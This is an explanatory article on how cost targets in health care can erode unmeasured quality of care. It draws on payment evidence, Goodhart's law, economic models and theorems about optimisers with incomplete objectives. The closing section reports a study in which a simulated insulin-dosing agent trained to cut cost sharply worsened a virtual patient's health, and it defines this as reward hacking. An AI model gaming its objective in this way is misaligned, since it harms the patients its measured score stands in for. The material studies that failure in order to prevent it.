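# Optimising cost in health care: how cost targets can harm unmeasured quality, and how objectives can be designed to prevent it

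## Why health systems target cost, and what a cost figure leaves out

A cost target in health care is a rule, contract or computer program that rewards a hospital, doctor or insurer for lowering measured spending. The measure may be a year's bills for one insured person or the cost of a single course of treatment. Governments and insurers set these targets because they believe that some of the care they buy doesn't help patients, and that the people who deliver care are best placed to identify and cut it. They are often right, but sometimes the savings come from cutting care that patients needed, and the spending figures are the same in both cases.

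A hospital might receive one fixed price for a hip replacement and the month of recovery after it, and keep whatever it does not spend. It can negotiate a lower price for an implant of the same quality. It can send a patient straight home who would otherwise have spent two weeks in a nursing facility without needing to. It can also send home a patient who lives alone on the third floor and cannot yet climb stairs. Each choice lowers the total cost, but someone who sees only the total cannot tell which one the hospital made.

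Health systems can save money without harming patients. *Cost of Joint Replacement Using Bundled Payment Models* (Navathe, Troxel and colleagues, 2017) studied 3,942 joint-replacement patients at Baptist Health System, a network of five Texas hospitals, between 2008 and 2015, as the network moved to fixed prices. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, paid 21% less for an uncomplicated replacement ($21,208, down from $26,785), while its payments for such episodes rose 5% nationally. The average price of an implant fell from $6,636 to $4,716. Spending per patient fell by 54% on inpatient rehabilitation and by 24% on nursing facilities. Readmissions and emergency visits did not change, and fewer patients had prolonged hospital stays. The later patients were about as sick as the earlier ones.

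That is a very good result, but it comes from one network that had volunteered, and implant costs were falling nationally anyway, by 15.5%. None of the quality measures covered whether patients could walk without pain. The fixed price in Baptist's earlier contract covered only the hospital stay, and spending after discharge fell only once a later contract counted it.

### How payment pushes care up or down

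Episode cost is all spending on one course of treatment, from the start of a hospital stay or procedure until a fixed number of days afterwards, which policymakers choose. The *Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, counts spending until 30 days after the patient leaves hospital. It runs from 2026 to 2030 and is compulsory for the hospitals it covers. In July, CMS (2026) announced that most US hospitals must join another programme, for hip, knee and ankle replacements, from January 2028. That programme counts spending over 90 days of recovery, according to the National Law Review's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Finalize Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement* (2026). Hospitals objected to compulsory participation, Halleman (2026) reported in *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient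 pay raise for 2027*.

Both programmes use bundled payment, which sets one target price for a whole episode of care and has the provider keep any savings or bear any losses. AAPM&R's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, a guide from a US association of rehabilitation physicians, adds that quality scores may change how much a hospital keeps or repays. Fee-for-service, the older arrangement, pays for each service delivered. Capitation is the furthest from fee-for-service, since it pays a fixed amount per person per period, whatever care that person uses.

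| Payment | Effect of one more service on the provider's margin | Effect of one more patient |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Usually raises it | Usually raises it |
| Bundled payment | Lowers it, inside the episode | Raises it if the patient is likely to cost less than the target price |
| Capitation | Lowers it | Raises it if the patient is likely to cost less than the fixed payment |

Bundled payment discourages care within an episode but does little to discourage starting one. A surgeon who performs an unnecessary hip operation still brings in the full target price. Under capitation, the same operation loses money because it brings in no extra payment.

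### Why payers choose cost

Health systems target cost partly because it is convenient to measure. Hospitals have to bill for nearly every patient, so cost data are available soon after treatment and in a single unit. Finding out whether a patient can climb stairs a year later requires contacting the patient. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists availability, low cost, immediacy and simplicity among the properties people want in a metric, and warns that designers too often settle for whatever is easy to measure.

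The better reason to target cost is waste. CMS's *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is wasteful, meaning that payers could eliminate it without worsening care or outcomes. Medicare spent about $1 trillion in 2023. If the same share of that were wasteful, the waste would be about $250 billion a year.

Useless care can also injure people, because an operation that does no good still carries the risks of anaesthesia and infection. CMS cites a 2019 study of Medicare claims which estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. Those providers are an extreme case, and ordinary overtreatment is presumably less deadly, but it still exposes patients to harm before any costs are cut.

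Some cuts lower spending without apparent harm to patients. Medicare tried requiring prior authorization (an insurer's approval before it will pay for a service) for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, and payments for the trips fell. CMS reports no adverse effect on emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths, even though reviewers had turned down some patients' trips.

The 25% estimate does not show which spending to cut. Healthcare Dive reports that the low-value services CMS has priced cost Medicare up to $5.8 billion in 2022. That is well under 1% of the programme's spending. Fraud accounts for some of the remaining waste. A payer cannot list much of the rest by service, because the same nursing-facility stay may be pointless for one patient and necessary for another. The payer therefore sets a target for total spending and leaves the hospital to decide which patients need the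 stay. Delegating that decision is the main attraction of a cost target, but it also creates the risk.

Fee-for-service is a biased baseline for judging cost targets because it already tends toward too much care. CMS describes it as payment for volume, which may encourage unnecessary tests and treatment. Yet researchers usually have to use it as the reference policy, the existing practice against which they compare an optimised one. A fall in services or spending could therefore come from cutting waste or from cutting care that patients needed, and only patients' outcomes can show which.

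### What the figure leaves out

An omitted quality is an aspect of care that matters to patients but does not enter the objective. When the objective is episode cost alone, the omissions include:

- Pain and function: whether the patient can walk, dress and get up the stairs.
- Delay. A patient who waits six months for surgery costs the episode no more than one who waits six weeks.
- Deaths and complications after the counting window. An infection on day 100 falls outside even a 90-day count. A death inside the window can lower the figure, since it ends the need for rehabilitation.
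- Work that shifts to families. A daughter who takes a fortnight off to help her father wash replaces a paid aide at no cost to the episode.
- Patients whom the hospital never admits. They have no episode at all.

Cost figures do capture some outcomes. A readmission within the window is expensive, so the hospital has a good reason to prevent it, and quality scores can add a few more outcomes. But patients missing from the data are easy to overlook. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study in which researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy were among the top predictors, though none of them makes sense as a risk factor for stroke. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received a billing code, so the model had largely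 learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Cost data have the same gap, because a low figure may belong to a healthy person or to a sick one who could not get an appointment.

Trilliant Health's *Episode Cost and Quality Are Not Correlated for LEJR Under TEAM*, a data vendor's analysis of lower-extremity joint replacement, found almost no correlation between hospitals' cost and quality (r = −0.1). This suggests that a hospital can be cheap without being bad. But the analysis compared hospitals at a single point in time, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a hospital is under pressure to cut costs.

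### Goodhart's law

A cost figure is a proxy, measured in place of what health systems actually want, which is good care without waste. A measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, and its popular wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had moved steadily with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that even a steady statistical pattern will "tend to collapse" once the authorities use it for control.

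*Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) holds that targets like New Zealand's six-hour limit on stays in emergency departments tend to bring real progress at first. In at least four health boards, staff gamed the limit by stopping the clock on patients who were still there, or by discharging them to short-stay units that existed only in name. Hamblin and Shuker describe the gaming as "gilding the lily". "Collapse" is therefore too strong a word for much of what happens in health care. The limit concerned time, not money, but a cost target could well follow the same course, and a study that stopped early would then record only the initial progress.

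Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects on the proxy also selects for noise. An insurer that sends its patients to the ten cheapest surgeons in a city gets some thrifty surgeons and some who merely had fit patients last year.
- *Extremal*: at unusual values of the proxy, the relationship that held in ordinary conditions no longer holds. Cutting the average nursing-facility stay from twenty days to fourteen may remove only idle days, while cutting it to three sends home people who cannot get out of a chair.
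- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal moved together for some reason that an intervention on the proxy does not touch. Patients who recover quickly go home early and cost little, but a hospital does not speed anyone's recovery by sending everyone home early.
- *Adversarial*: another party, with aims of its own, exploits the proxy. A hospital whose target price rises with the sickness of its patients writes down more diagnoses.

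The regressional case has simple arithmetic. Manheim and Garrabrant write M = G + noise, where M is the measured value and G the true one. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and bell-shaped, and count both M and G from their averages. The best guess of the true value is then

E[G | M] = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

If half the variance in cost among surgeons is luck, a surgeon who looks $4,000 cheaper than average is probably about $2,000 cheaper. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to correct for, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can apply the discount. The discount corrects the forecast, but surgeons chosen for their low measured costs will still tend to be less cheap than they looked, and in that sense Manheim and Garrabrant are right that nobody can avoid the effect. The extremal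 variant is harder to anticipate, because the change may be sharp and fall outside past data.

### Less care, cheaper patients, moved costs

These mechanisms explain why a proxy and a goal diverge. In practice, a hospital can respond to a cost target in three ways.

A provider can lower its costs by giving the same patient less care, with fewer nights, fewer therapy sessions or an earlier discharge. If the omitted care was useless, this is the intended saving. If it was useful, outcomes should get worse among patients who were equally sick at the start, and a careful study can look for that.

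Selecting cheaper patients is hard to detect. A hospital that turns away a frail 85-year-old with diabetes lowers its average cost without changing the treatment of anyone it accepts. Its results may improve, so a study of only admitted patients will miss the harm to those turned away. The usual defence is risk adjustment, which corrects a payment or score for how sick the patients were at the start. It works only to the extent that the recorded diagnoses account for what makes a patient expensive.

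The hospital can also keep treatment much the same but change how it is coded or move costs outside what the target counts. It can record extra diagnoses to raise the target price, or book an expensive follow-up for day 31, just after a 30-day payment period ends. Patients may not notice a change in coding, which saves the payer money only on paper, but families notice when the hospital shifts costs to them.

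All three appear in research on health-care targets in general. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, compiled 48 unintended consequences from 41 papers and interviews with 147 people in Ontario's cancer and kidney services. "Tunnel vision", the neglect of whatever goes unmeasured, is among the most common in the literature. The list also includes cherry-picking of patients and upcoding of records, along with favourable effects such as better morale and new collaboration. The count does not show how often each consequence occurs, and Li and Evans cite a finding that 89% of the cancer-care indicators Ontario's agency had prioritised showed sustained improvement.

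At Baptist, the severity of patients' conditions remained stable, which suggests that the network was not selecting healthier patients, and the flat readmission rate is evidence against gross undertreatment. Some work may still have shifted to other people, because the network replaced some facility stays with local home-care services and the study did not measure who helped patients between visits.

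### Who does the optimising

An optimiser is any person, organisation or program that searches for the actions that score best on a stated objective. At Baptist the optimisers were managers and surgeons, who agreed on a standard set of implants under a scheme that shared the savings. Owners optimise indirectly, by choosing the managers and setting the margins they must reach. Insurers use prior authorization, which is meant to limit unnecessary care but can also delay or deny care that patients need, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*.

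Unlike these, a machine-learning model has a measure as its target from the start, because, as Thomas and Uminsky point out, training consists of adjusting the model until it does well on that measure. A discharge nurse may keep a patient another night because he cannot manage stairs, whatever the budget, but a program that schedules discharges will do so only if its calculation includes his ability to climb stairs or a proxy for it. Several kinds of optimiser often work together. In a pilot across six states, CMS pays technology companies a share of the spending they avert by reviewing requests for treatment, and adjusts the payment for the accuracy and speed of their decisions.

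## Why an omitted quality falls: the theory

A cost target rewards lower spending. Qualities outside the target, such as whether patients can climb stairs when they go home, tend to fall because good care and low cost depend on the same nurses, beds and money. Economists have modelled this since the 1980s, and computer scientists have more recently proved similar results about programs. In most of these models, some cutting helps at first. It is harder to determine what makes an optimiser stop cutting, and whether it stops before further cuts do harm.

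### A joint replacement with $11,000 to cut

In an invented example, a hospital receives a fixed price for each episode, meaning a hip replacement and the recovery afterwards. It could cut up to $11,000 from what it spends on an episode. The first $3,000 is waste, perhaps an overpriced implant and some unneeded days in a nursing facility. Each further $1,000 removes care that the patient needed. The hospital cuts the least useful care first, so the fourth $1,000 causes $500 of harm, and each $1,000 after that causes $500 more harm than the one before, up to $4,000 for the eleventh. Harm here means everything that patients and other people lose, in dollars, and for now the hospital bears none of it.

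| Total cut (the measured saving) | Harm from the last $1,000 | Total harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| $4,000 | $500 | $500 | $3,500 |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| $6,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $7,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| $8,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $500 |
| $9,000 | $3,000 | $10,500 | –$1,500 |
| $10,000 | $3,500 | $14,000 | –$4,000 |
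| $11,000 | $4,000 | $18,000 | –$7,000 |

Net value peaks at $3,500, with cuts of $4,000 or $5,000. These cuts do the patient $500 or $1,500 of harm, so they are ideal only if a dollar saved counts the same as a dollar of harm. Beyond $5,000, each further $1,000 cut does more harm than it saves. The accounts don't show this, because they measure only the saving, which keeps rising by $1,000 with each step.

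Cuts of $6,000 to $8,000 are easy to misjudge, because a researcher who compares the hospital with its practice before any cuts will correctly find an improvement. But a cut of $8,000 leaves only $500 of the gain, and a cut of $9,000 makes the episode worse than it was with all its waste.

The example assumes that managers can tell waste from useful care. If they instead cut everything by the same percentage, the harm starts with the first dollar cut.

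### Two tasks, one of them measured

A discharge nurse has to get patients out of hospital cheaply and make sure they will cope at home, but the accounts record only how well she does the first, and nobody records the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled jobs like this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples was a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who may neglect curiosity and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

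In the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) that depends on both together. The employer sees only a noisy measure of t₁ and pays a fixed wage plus s dollars for each unit measured. The worker adds effort to the measured task until a little more would cost her as much as it pays (C₁ = s). She earns nothing extra for the other task, so she does it only until more would become a burden (C₂ = 0). Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that this point lies above zero effort, because people enjoy their work somewhat and will do some of it unprompted.

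The effect of raising s on the unmeasured task depends on C₁₂, which measures how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. An hour on the phone looking for a cheaper nursing facility leaves the nurse with less time and patience for the patient's daughter. She cuts back on the unpaid task, and each extra unit of t₁ lowers t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is the rate at which the unpaid task gets harder as she does more of it.

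An employer who values both tasks should allow for that loss. As long as the worker does some of each, the best reward is

s = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + Rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, so the top line is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the other. The bottom line makes the reward smaller when the measure is noisy (σ² is the variance of the noise) and the worker dislikes risk (R is how much she dislikes it), because she wants compensation for an uncertain income. C₁₁ is the rate at which the measured task gets harder.

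A made-up example shows how much the unmeasured task matters. Suppose the measure has no noise, and B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks do not affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), the best reward is 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best reward drops to 0.5. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and the unmeasured task is three times as valuable as the measured one, the best reward is –0.5, so the employer does better to discourage the measured work even though it is useful.

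The result reverses when C₁₂ is negative and the tasks are complements. A nurse who checks a patient's prescriptions to cancel duplicates may also notice a dangerous combination. With C₁₂ at –0.5 and the other numbers back at 1, the best reward is 1.5. Paying for savings then improves unmeasured care, so a payer should reward savings more strongly than if saving had no effect on that care. In this model, whether cost targets do harm therefore depends on how the tasks interact on a particular ward.

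At the other extreme, the worker has a single stock of attention and does not mind how she divides it, so any reward for the measured task draws all of her attention there. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a flat wage, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom penalise late completion, although delays are common and miserable for the owner. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such penalties, and they attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check the quality of the work.

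*Multitasking and mixed systems for provider payment* (Eggleston, 2005) applied the model to health care. In it, providers supply two kinds of quality, and the insurer can write only one into a contract. *Incentives in Healthcare Payment Systems* (Ma and Mak, 2019), a review of payment theory, reports Eggleston's finding that paying for the contracted kind raises it and lowers the other. The insurer can partly offset that fall by bearing more of the cost of care, which weakens the provider's reason to skimp.

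### A doctor who answers to the patient and the hospital

Sharing costs in this way was an older idea. In 1983 Medicare stopped reimbursing hospitals for whatever they spent and began paying a fixed price for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, asked how much care patients would get under the new rule. In their model, a doctor chooses the quantity of hospital care, q, and the fully insured patient accepts it. The doctor cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit, since the hospital supplies the beds and equipment she needs. Ellis and McGuire write α for the profit she would give up for one dollar of benefit to the patient.

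Let b(q) be the benefit of one more unit of care after q units, and c its cost. When the payer reimburses every cost, extra care costs the hospital nothing, so the doctor keeps adding care until b(q) = 0. The patient stays in hospital until another day would do no good. That is too long, because the last few days cost more than they are worth.

Under a fixed price the hospital pays for each extra day itself, and the doctor stops where

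αb(q) = c.

If α is 1, she stops ordering days when the benefit of another day equals its cost, which is the right amount. If α is 0.5, she orders a day that costs $1,000 only if it is worth at least $2,000 to the patient. Ellis and McGuire thought that α was most likely between 0 and 1, because hospitals have bargaining power over doctors and patients have little.

In the invented hospital, a doctor of this kind approves another $1,000 cut as long as α times the harm is less than $1,000. With α at 1, the proper weight, the cuts stop at $4,000 or $5,000, where net value peaks. With α at 0.5, they stop at $6,000 or $7,000. With α at 0.25, they continue to $10,000 or $11,000, and the outcome is about as bad as with a doctor who doesn't care about the harm at all.

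Ellis and McGuire propose a mixed payment, in which the hospital receives a smaller fixed sum plus a share r of its actual costs. Each extra day then costs the hospital only (1 − r)c, and the doctor stops where αb(q) = (1 − r)c. If the payer sets r = 1 − α, the two α's cancel and b(q) = c again. If α is 0.5, for example, the payer should cover half the costs. Mixed payment also reduces two side effects of a fixed price, because the hospital gains less by admitting people who barely need treatment and loses less on those who need a lot.

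The payer has to know α to choose r. Ellis and McGuire suggest estimating α by comparing how strongly providers respond to what they are paid with how strongly patients respond to what they are charged, though they expected the comparison to be rough. Doctors also differ in how much they care about patients, and Ma and Mak report that when the payer doesn't know this for a given provider, even a mixed payment may fail to produce the right amount of care.

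The evidence that Ma and Mak review mostly supports the model. In a laboratory experiment, medical students and other students gave imaginary patients too much treatment when the payer reimbursed each service and too little when it paid a fixed sum. Under a mixture of the two, they came closest to what was best for the patient. Quebec offered its doctors a mixed scheme in 1999, and those who joined provided 6.15% fewer services and spent 3.81% more time with each patient. But these doctors chose to join, so they may already have preferred to work that way. After Medicare's change in 1983, hospital stays became shorter, as the model predicts, but researchers disagreed about whether average quality fell.

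### An objective with something missing

A program that schedules discharges has an α of zero for anything its designers left out of its objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved what such an optimiser does in the long run. In their model, people value L attributes of the world. For a hip replacement, these might be money saved, survival, freedom from pain, and the time that relatives keep for themselves. The objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The attributes all compete for limited resources, so once no resources are spare, more of one attribute means less of another.

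The paper's first theorem is that if the optimiser ever settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose the optimiser had settled with freedom from pain above its minimum. It could then lower freedom from pain a little, use the resources this released to save slightly more money, and get a better score, so it had not settled after all. The lowest possible level may still be tolerable. If the law guarantees every patient adequate pain relief, the optimiser can push pain relief no lower than that guarantee.

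The second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is as bad as one cares to imagine:

- People are better off with more of every attribute, and small changes in an attribute make small differences.
- The optimiser pushes its score as high as the score can go.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of possible states that are at least as good as any given level is compact.)
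- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

If these conditions hold, then for any level of well-being, however low, the optimiser will end up below it, whatever method it uses and whichever J attributes the designer picked.

The reason is much the same as in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the third condition holds when, among other things, each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less value than the one before. The optimiser keeps adding to plentiful attributes, where another unit is worth little, by taking from increasingly scarce ones, where each further loss does at least as much harm as the last. Eventually the losses exceed the gains, but the score does not reflect this. They illustrate this with a website that ranks content for its users, giving the true objective four attributes and the proxy only two of them. Whichever two they chose, well-being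 eventually fell below its starting level.

"Without limit" here means that the lower the minimum, the worse the final result. For any fixed minimum the loss is finite, and the invented hospital stops at –$7,000 because it has nothing left to cut. In health care some minimums are very low, because patients can die, and few people would trade a life for any saving on implants. But real hospitals seldom push a target as far as it will go, and the theorem does not show how soon the losses begin. Years of real improvement could come first, and the savings at Baptist may be an example.

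Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the optimiser has to keep every attribute missing from the objective at its starting level, a better score is a real improvement. A person can also revise the objective at short intervals to name whatever matters most at the time. This works if the optimiser does not waste resources and cannot change much between revisions. Both remedies are hard to apply, the first because nobody has a full list of the missing attributes.

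### When the measure's errors are large

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy perfectly measures the attributes it includes and omits the rest. A proxy can also include everything but measure it with slight error, as with the surgeons whose costs look low partly through luck. If the errors are normally distributed, choosing those surgeons saves less than their measured costs suggest but is still worthwhile.

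El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that this reassuring result depends on the bell shape. They start from the same equation, in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error. They keep only the options that score best on M and check whether M and G are still correlated among them. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the correlation fades to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further selection does harm.

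If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, the correlation fades so slowly that selection keeps working in almost any practical case. Selection can fail if the error follows a power law, under which very large errors are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine such errors with a goal G that can only vary between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average value of G rises at first, then drops sharply, and ends up no better than under random selection.

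Their explanation uses one line of algebra. Take the options that score above some high mark m. Among those with a true value of g, the average score is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

where β is greater than 3 and sets how quickly large errors become rare. This average is higher when g is lower. An option with a poor true value needs an enormous error to get past the mark at all, and enormous errors of this kind tend to overshoot by a long way. So the very best scores belong, on average, to the worst of the options that passed.

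El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out roughly how strict a selection can be before this sets in. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it may be unwise to pick anything narrower than the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. An insurer that sends its patients to the cheapest few surgeons in a city is well past these limits if the errors in its cost data are of this kind, but it has little to worry about if they are close to a bell curve. When the goal varies more wildly than the error, an extreme score usually reflects an extreme value of the goal, and the measure stays excellent however strict the selection.

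These results all assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the true outcome, G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, yet the expected value of G falls without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens because extreme errors are most likely where G is worst. Episode cost somewhat fits this pattern, since an early death can produce one of the lowest bills.

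### What makes a hospital stop

Real hospitals rarely cut everything they could, partly because they have to pay for some of the harm. Suppose that half the harm in the invented hospital consisted of infections and falls that it had to treat within the episode. Its own saving would then peak at cuts of $6,000 or $7,000, and managers with no interest in patients would stop there instead of at $11,000. If the doctors also gave half weight to the harm that patients bear, the cuts would stop at $5,000, where net value is highest, though neither protection would be enough by itself.

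That only works for harm that is expensive to treat. A deep wound infection on day ten costs the hospital thousands of dollars, so it has a financial reason to prevent one. A hip that stays stiff and painful may cost the hospital nothing, because the patient goes home and puts up with it.

When providers lose little by causing this sort of harm, much depends on their professional ethics, the α in Ellis and McGuire's model. Ma and Mak cite a study in which surgeons' quality responded four times as strongly to their own motivation as to profit, and an experiment in which medical students differed widely in how much they would give up for a patient. Acquatella, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives*, note that systems built on salaries or fixed budgets often rely on such altruism for good care.

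Ethics can weaken under pressure, though. Ellis and McGuire point out that a hospital on a fixed price does best with doctors whose α is low, and they expected the most cost-conscious hospitals to drop doctors with a higher α over time. Doctors also can't give weight to harm they don't know about, as when a surgeon never hears that her patient spent a month sleeping on the sofa.

Reputation could also protect quality if patients avoided hospitals that skimp. Ma and Mak explain that a hospital earning a margin on each patient has a reason to attract more of them by providing better care. In theory, the payer can set a fixed price at which the profit from those extra patients leads the hospital to provide exactly the right quality. This fails when quality has several dimensions, unless patients weigh them against each other as society would. Chalkley and Malcomson (1998) similarly conclude,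 in *Contracting for Health Services with Unmonitored Quality*, that a payer has too few controls for care with many dimensions, because it can adjust only what it pays for patients treated, for costs, and for the number of people who seek treatment.

Patients respond to quality when they can see it. In *Choice of hospital*, Gutacker, Siciliani and colleagues (2016) studied planned hip replacements in England between April 2010 and March 2013. Hospitals received a fixed national price for the operation. Before surgery, they had to invite patients to fill in a questionnaire about pain and daily activities, and a central agency sent another six months later. The health service published each hospital's average improvement. A hospital whose improvement was one standard deviation higher attracted up to 9.8% more patients. With emergency hip patients as a control group, the effect was 4.4%. A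 similar rise in readmissions reduced demand by 6.8%, and a similar rise in deaths reduced it by only 0.7%.

This is good evidence that reputation can protect pain relief and mobility, which a cost figure leaves out. But it comes from a system that collects and publishes the scores, and it concerns an operation that patients have months to plan. Ambulances, by contrast, usually take heart-attack patients to the closest hospital or one with which the service is affiliated, as Colla, Bynum and colleagues (2018) observe in *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the US Medicare Population*. Ellis and McGuire had a further doubt about relying on reputation, because the sickest patients have the most reason to seek out a good hospital, and under a fixed price they are the ones a hospital would rather not have. English hospitals could not refuse these patients, because they had to accept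 every suitable referral.

The threat of a lawsuit seems to be a weaker restraint. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals at greater risk of being sued give better care. Most of the studies found no association. The reviewers found no evidence of a link between this risk and avoidable hospital admissions or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as patient satisfaction, five found a significant link in at least some analyses.

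An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that the reviewers pooled subtle changes in state law with more direct measures of risk, which may have biased the result toward finding no effect. There is some support for a more specific effect. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improved where the law began to expect a higher standard of care, but no decline after states capped damages.

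One likely reason for the weak effect is that injured patients seldom sue and few receive any compensation, according to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*. Ellis and McGuire thought that lawsuits would deter the worst negligence, but that a careful hospital could still cut its services below an acceptable level. In the invented hospital, the sixth $1,000 might pay for two physiotherapy sessions and a night on the ward, and a court would probably struggle to call omitting them negligent.

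Most of these defences fail to catch harm that appears late. If an artificial hip loosens after five years, that adds nothing to the cost of a 90-day episode, and a questionnaire at six months misses it too. Acquatella and colleagues make the same point about prevention, arguing that providers on fixed revenue have a financial reason to offer preventive care only if it saves them money straight away.

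Holmstrom and Milgrom's model helps to explain this. They extend it to workers who look after a valuable asset that someone else owns, and show that a strong reward for current output leads these workers to neglect the asset. They note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no bonus tied to sales or profit, whereas franchisees, who have a stake in the long-term value of the business, keep at least 90% of their sales. A patient's hip is a similar asset. If it still works well in ten years, the benefit goes to the patient and whoever is paying for her care by then, but the hospital's bonus depends on this quarter's results.

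The hospital never sees some other harm because somebody else bears it. When relatives do the work of a paid aide, the hospital has nothing to treat, and the surgeon sees a patient who is recovering well. Six months later the patient may report a good result on the questionnaire, partly because the relatives helped.

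## Simulated agents that minimise treatment cost

Few hospitals pursue a cost target as far as the theorem on incomplete objectives assumes, but a computer program will if its designers allow it. Testing such a program on real patients would be unethical, so researchers use simulated ones.

These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible.

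### A diabetic patient and the cost of his insulin

A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin and has to take it as a drug. Too little insulin lets blood glucose climb, and too much can make it fall dangerously low. The program SimGlucose simulates such a patient and extends a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) put an agent in charge of the patient's insulin and gave it a reward that put saving money first.

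They also kept a second score, which they did not use to train the agent. This "true reward" was a standard measure of the health risk from the patient's glucose levels. The reference policy imitated a conventional automatic controller, which sets each dose based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The simulator's designers had tuned that controller themselves, so it was a reasonable standard of care.

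The agent started as a copy of the reference policy and was then trained to minimise cost. Its health-risk score, where lower is better, rose from 72,600 to 599,000. Another agent, trained directly on health, reached 43,400, so it was possible to improve on the conventional controller. These scores, which were originally reported as negative rewards, are medians over five training runs. The cost-minimising agent's results hardly differed between runs.

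Laidlaw and colleagues do not translate the score into clinical events, so a score eight times as high does not mean eight times as many comas or deaths. They also wanted to test remedies for the harm, so they tuned the training settings partly to ensure that the agent would optimise cost thoroughly and cause harm. The result therefore shows that a cost objective can ruin treatment, but not how often this would happen.

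### When a cheap policy counts as reward hacking

Optimising a score can cause harm without being reward hacking. An agent told to maximise a patient's health risk would do terrible harm, but nobody would call health risk a reasonable proxy for health. A definition of reward hacking has to exclude such cases and set a threshold for how bad the outcome must be. Other researchers had earlier called a proxy safe only if it was equivalent to the true objective up to scaling, a condition that hardly any real proxy meets.

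Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to solve both problems. A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true objective under existing practice:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / σ(proxy)] × [(true − its mean) / σ(true)], with r > 0.

The average covers the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy, weighted by frequency, and σ is the standard deviation. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less of the true objective than the reference policy does.

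A hypothetical hospital illustrates both parts. Most of its patients stay the usual time, a few go home early because they have recovered quickly, and a very few go home early while still unfit. Suppose that a patient who goes home early gains one point if fit and loses one point if unfit, and that every early discharge saves the same amount of money.

| | Usual stay | Home early, fit | Home early, unfit |
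|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Plan A | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Plan B | 81% | 9% | 10% |

Plans A and B save exactly the same amount, but plan A makes patients better off and plan B makes them worse off than they were, so plan B is reward hacking. Savings and benefit to patients have a correlation of 0.78 under existing practice, but this did not show that savings could be a poor proxy under a new plan, because the data came from a hospital where unfit patients seldom went home early.

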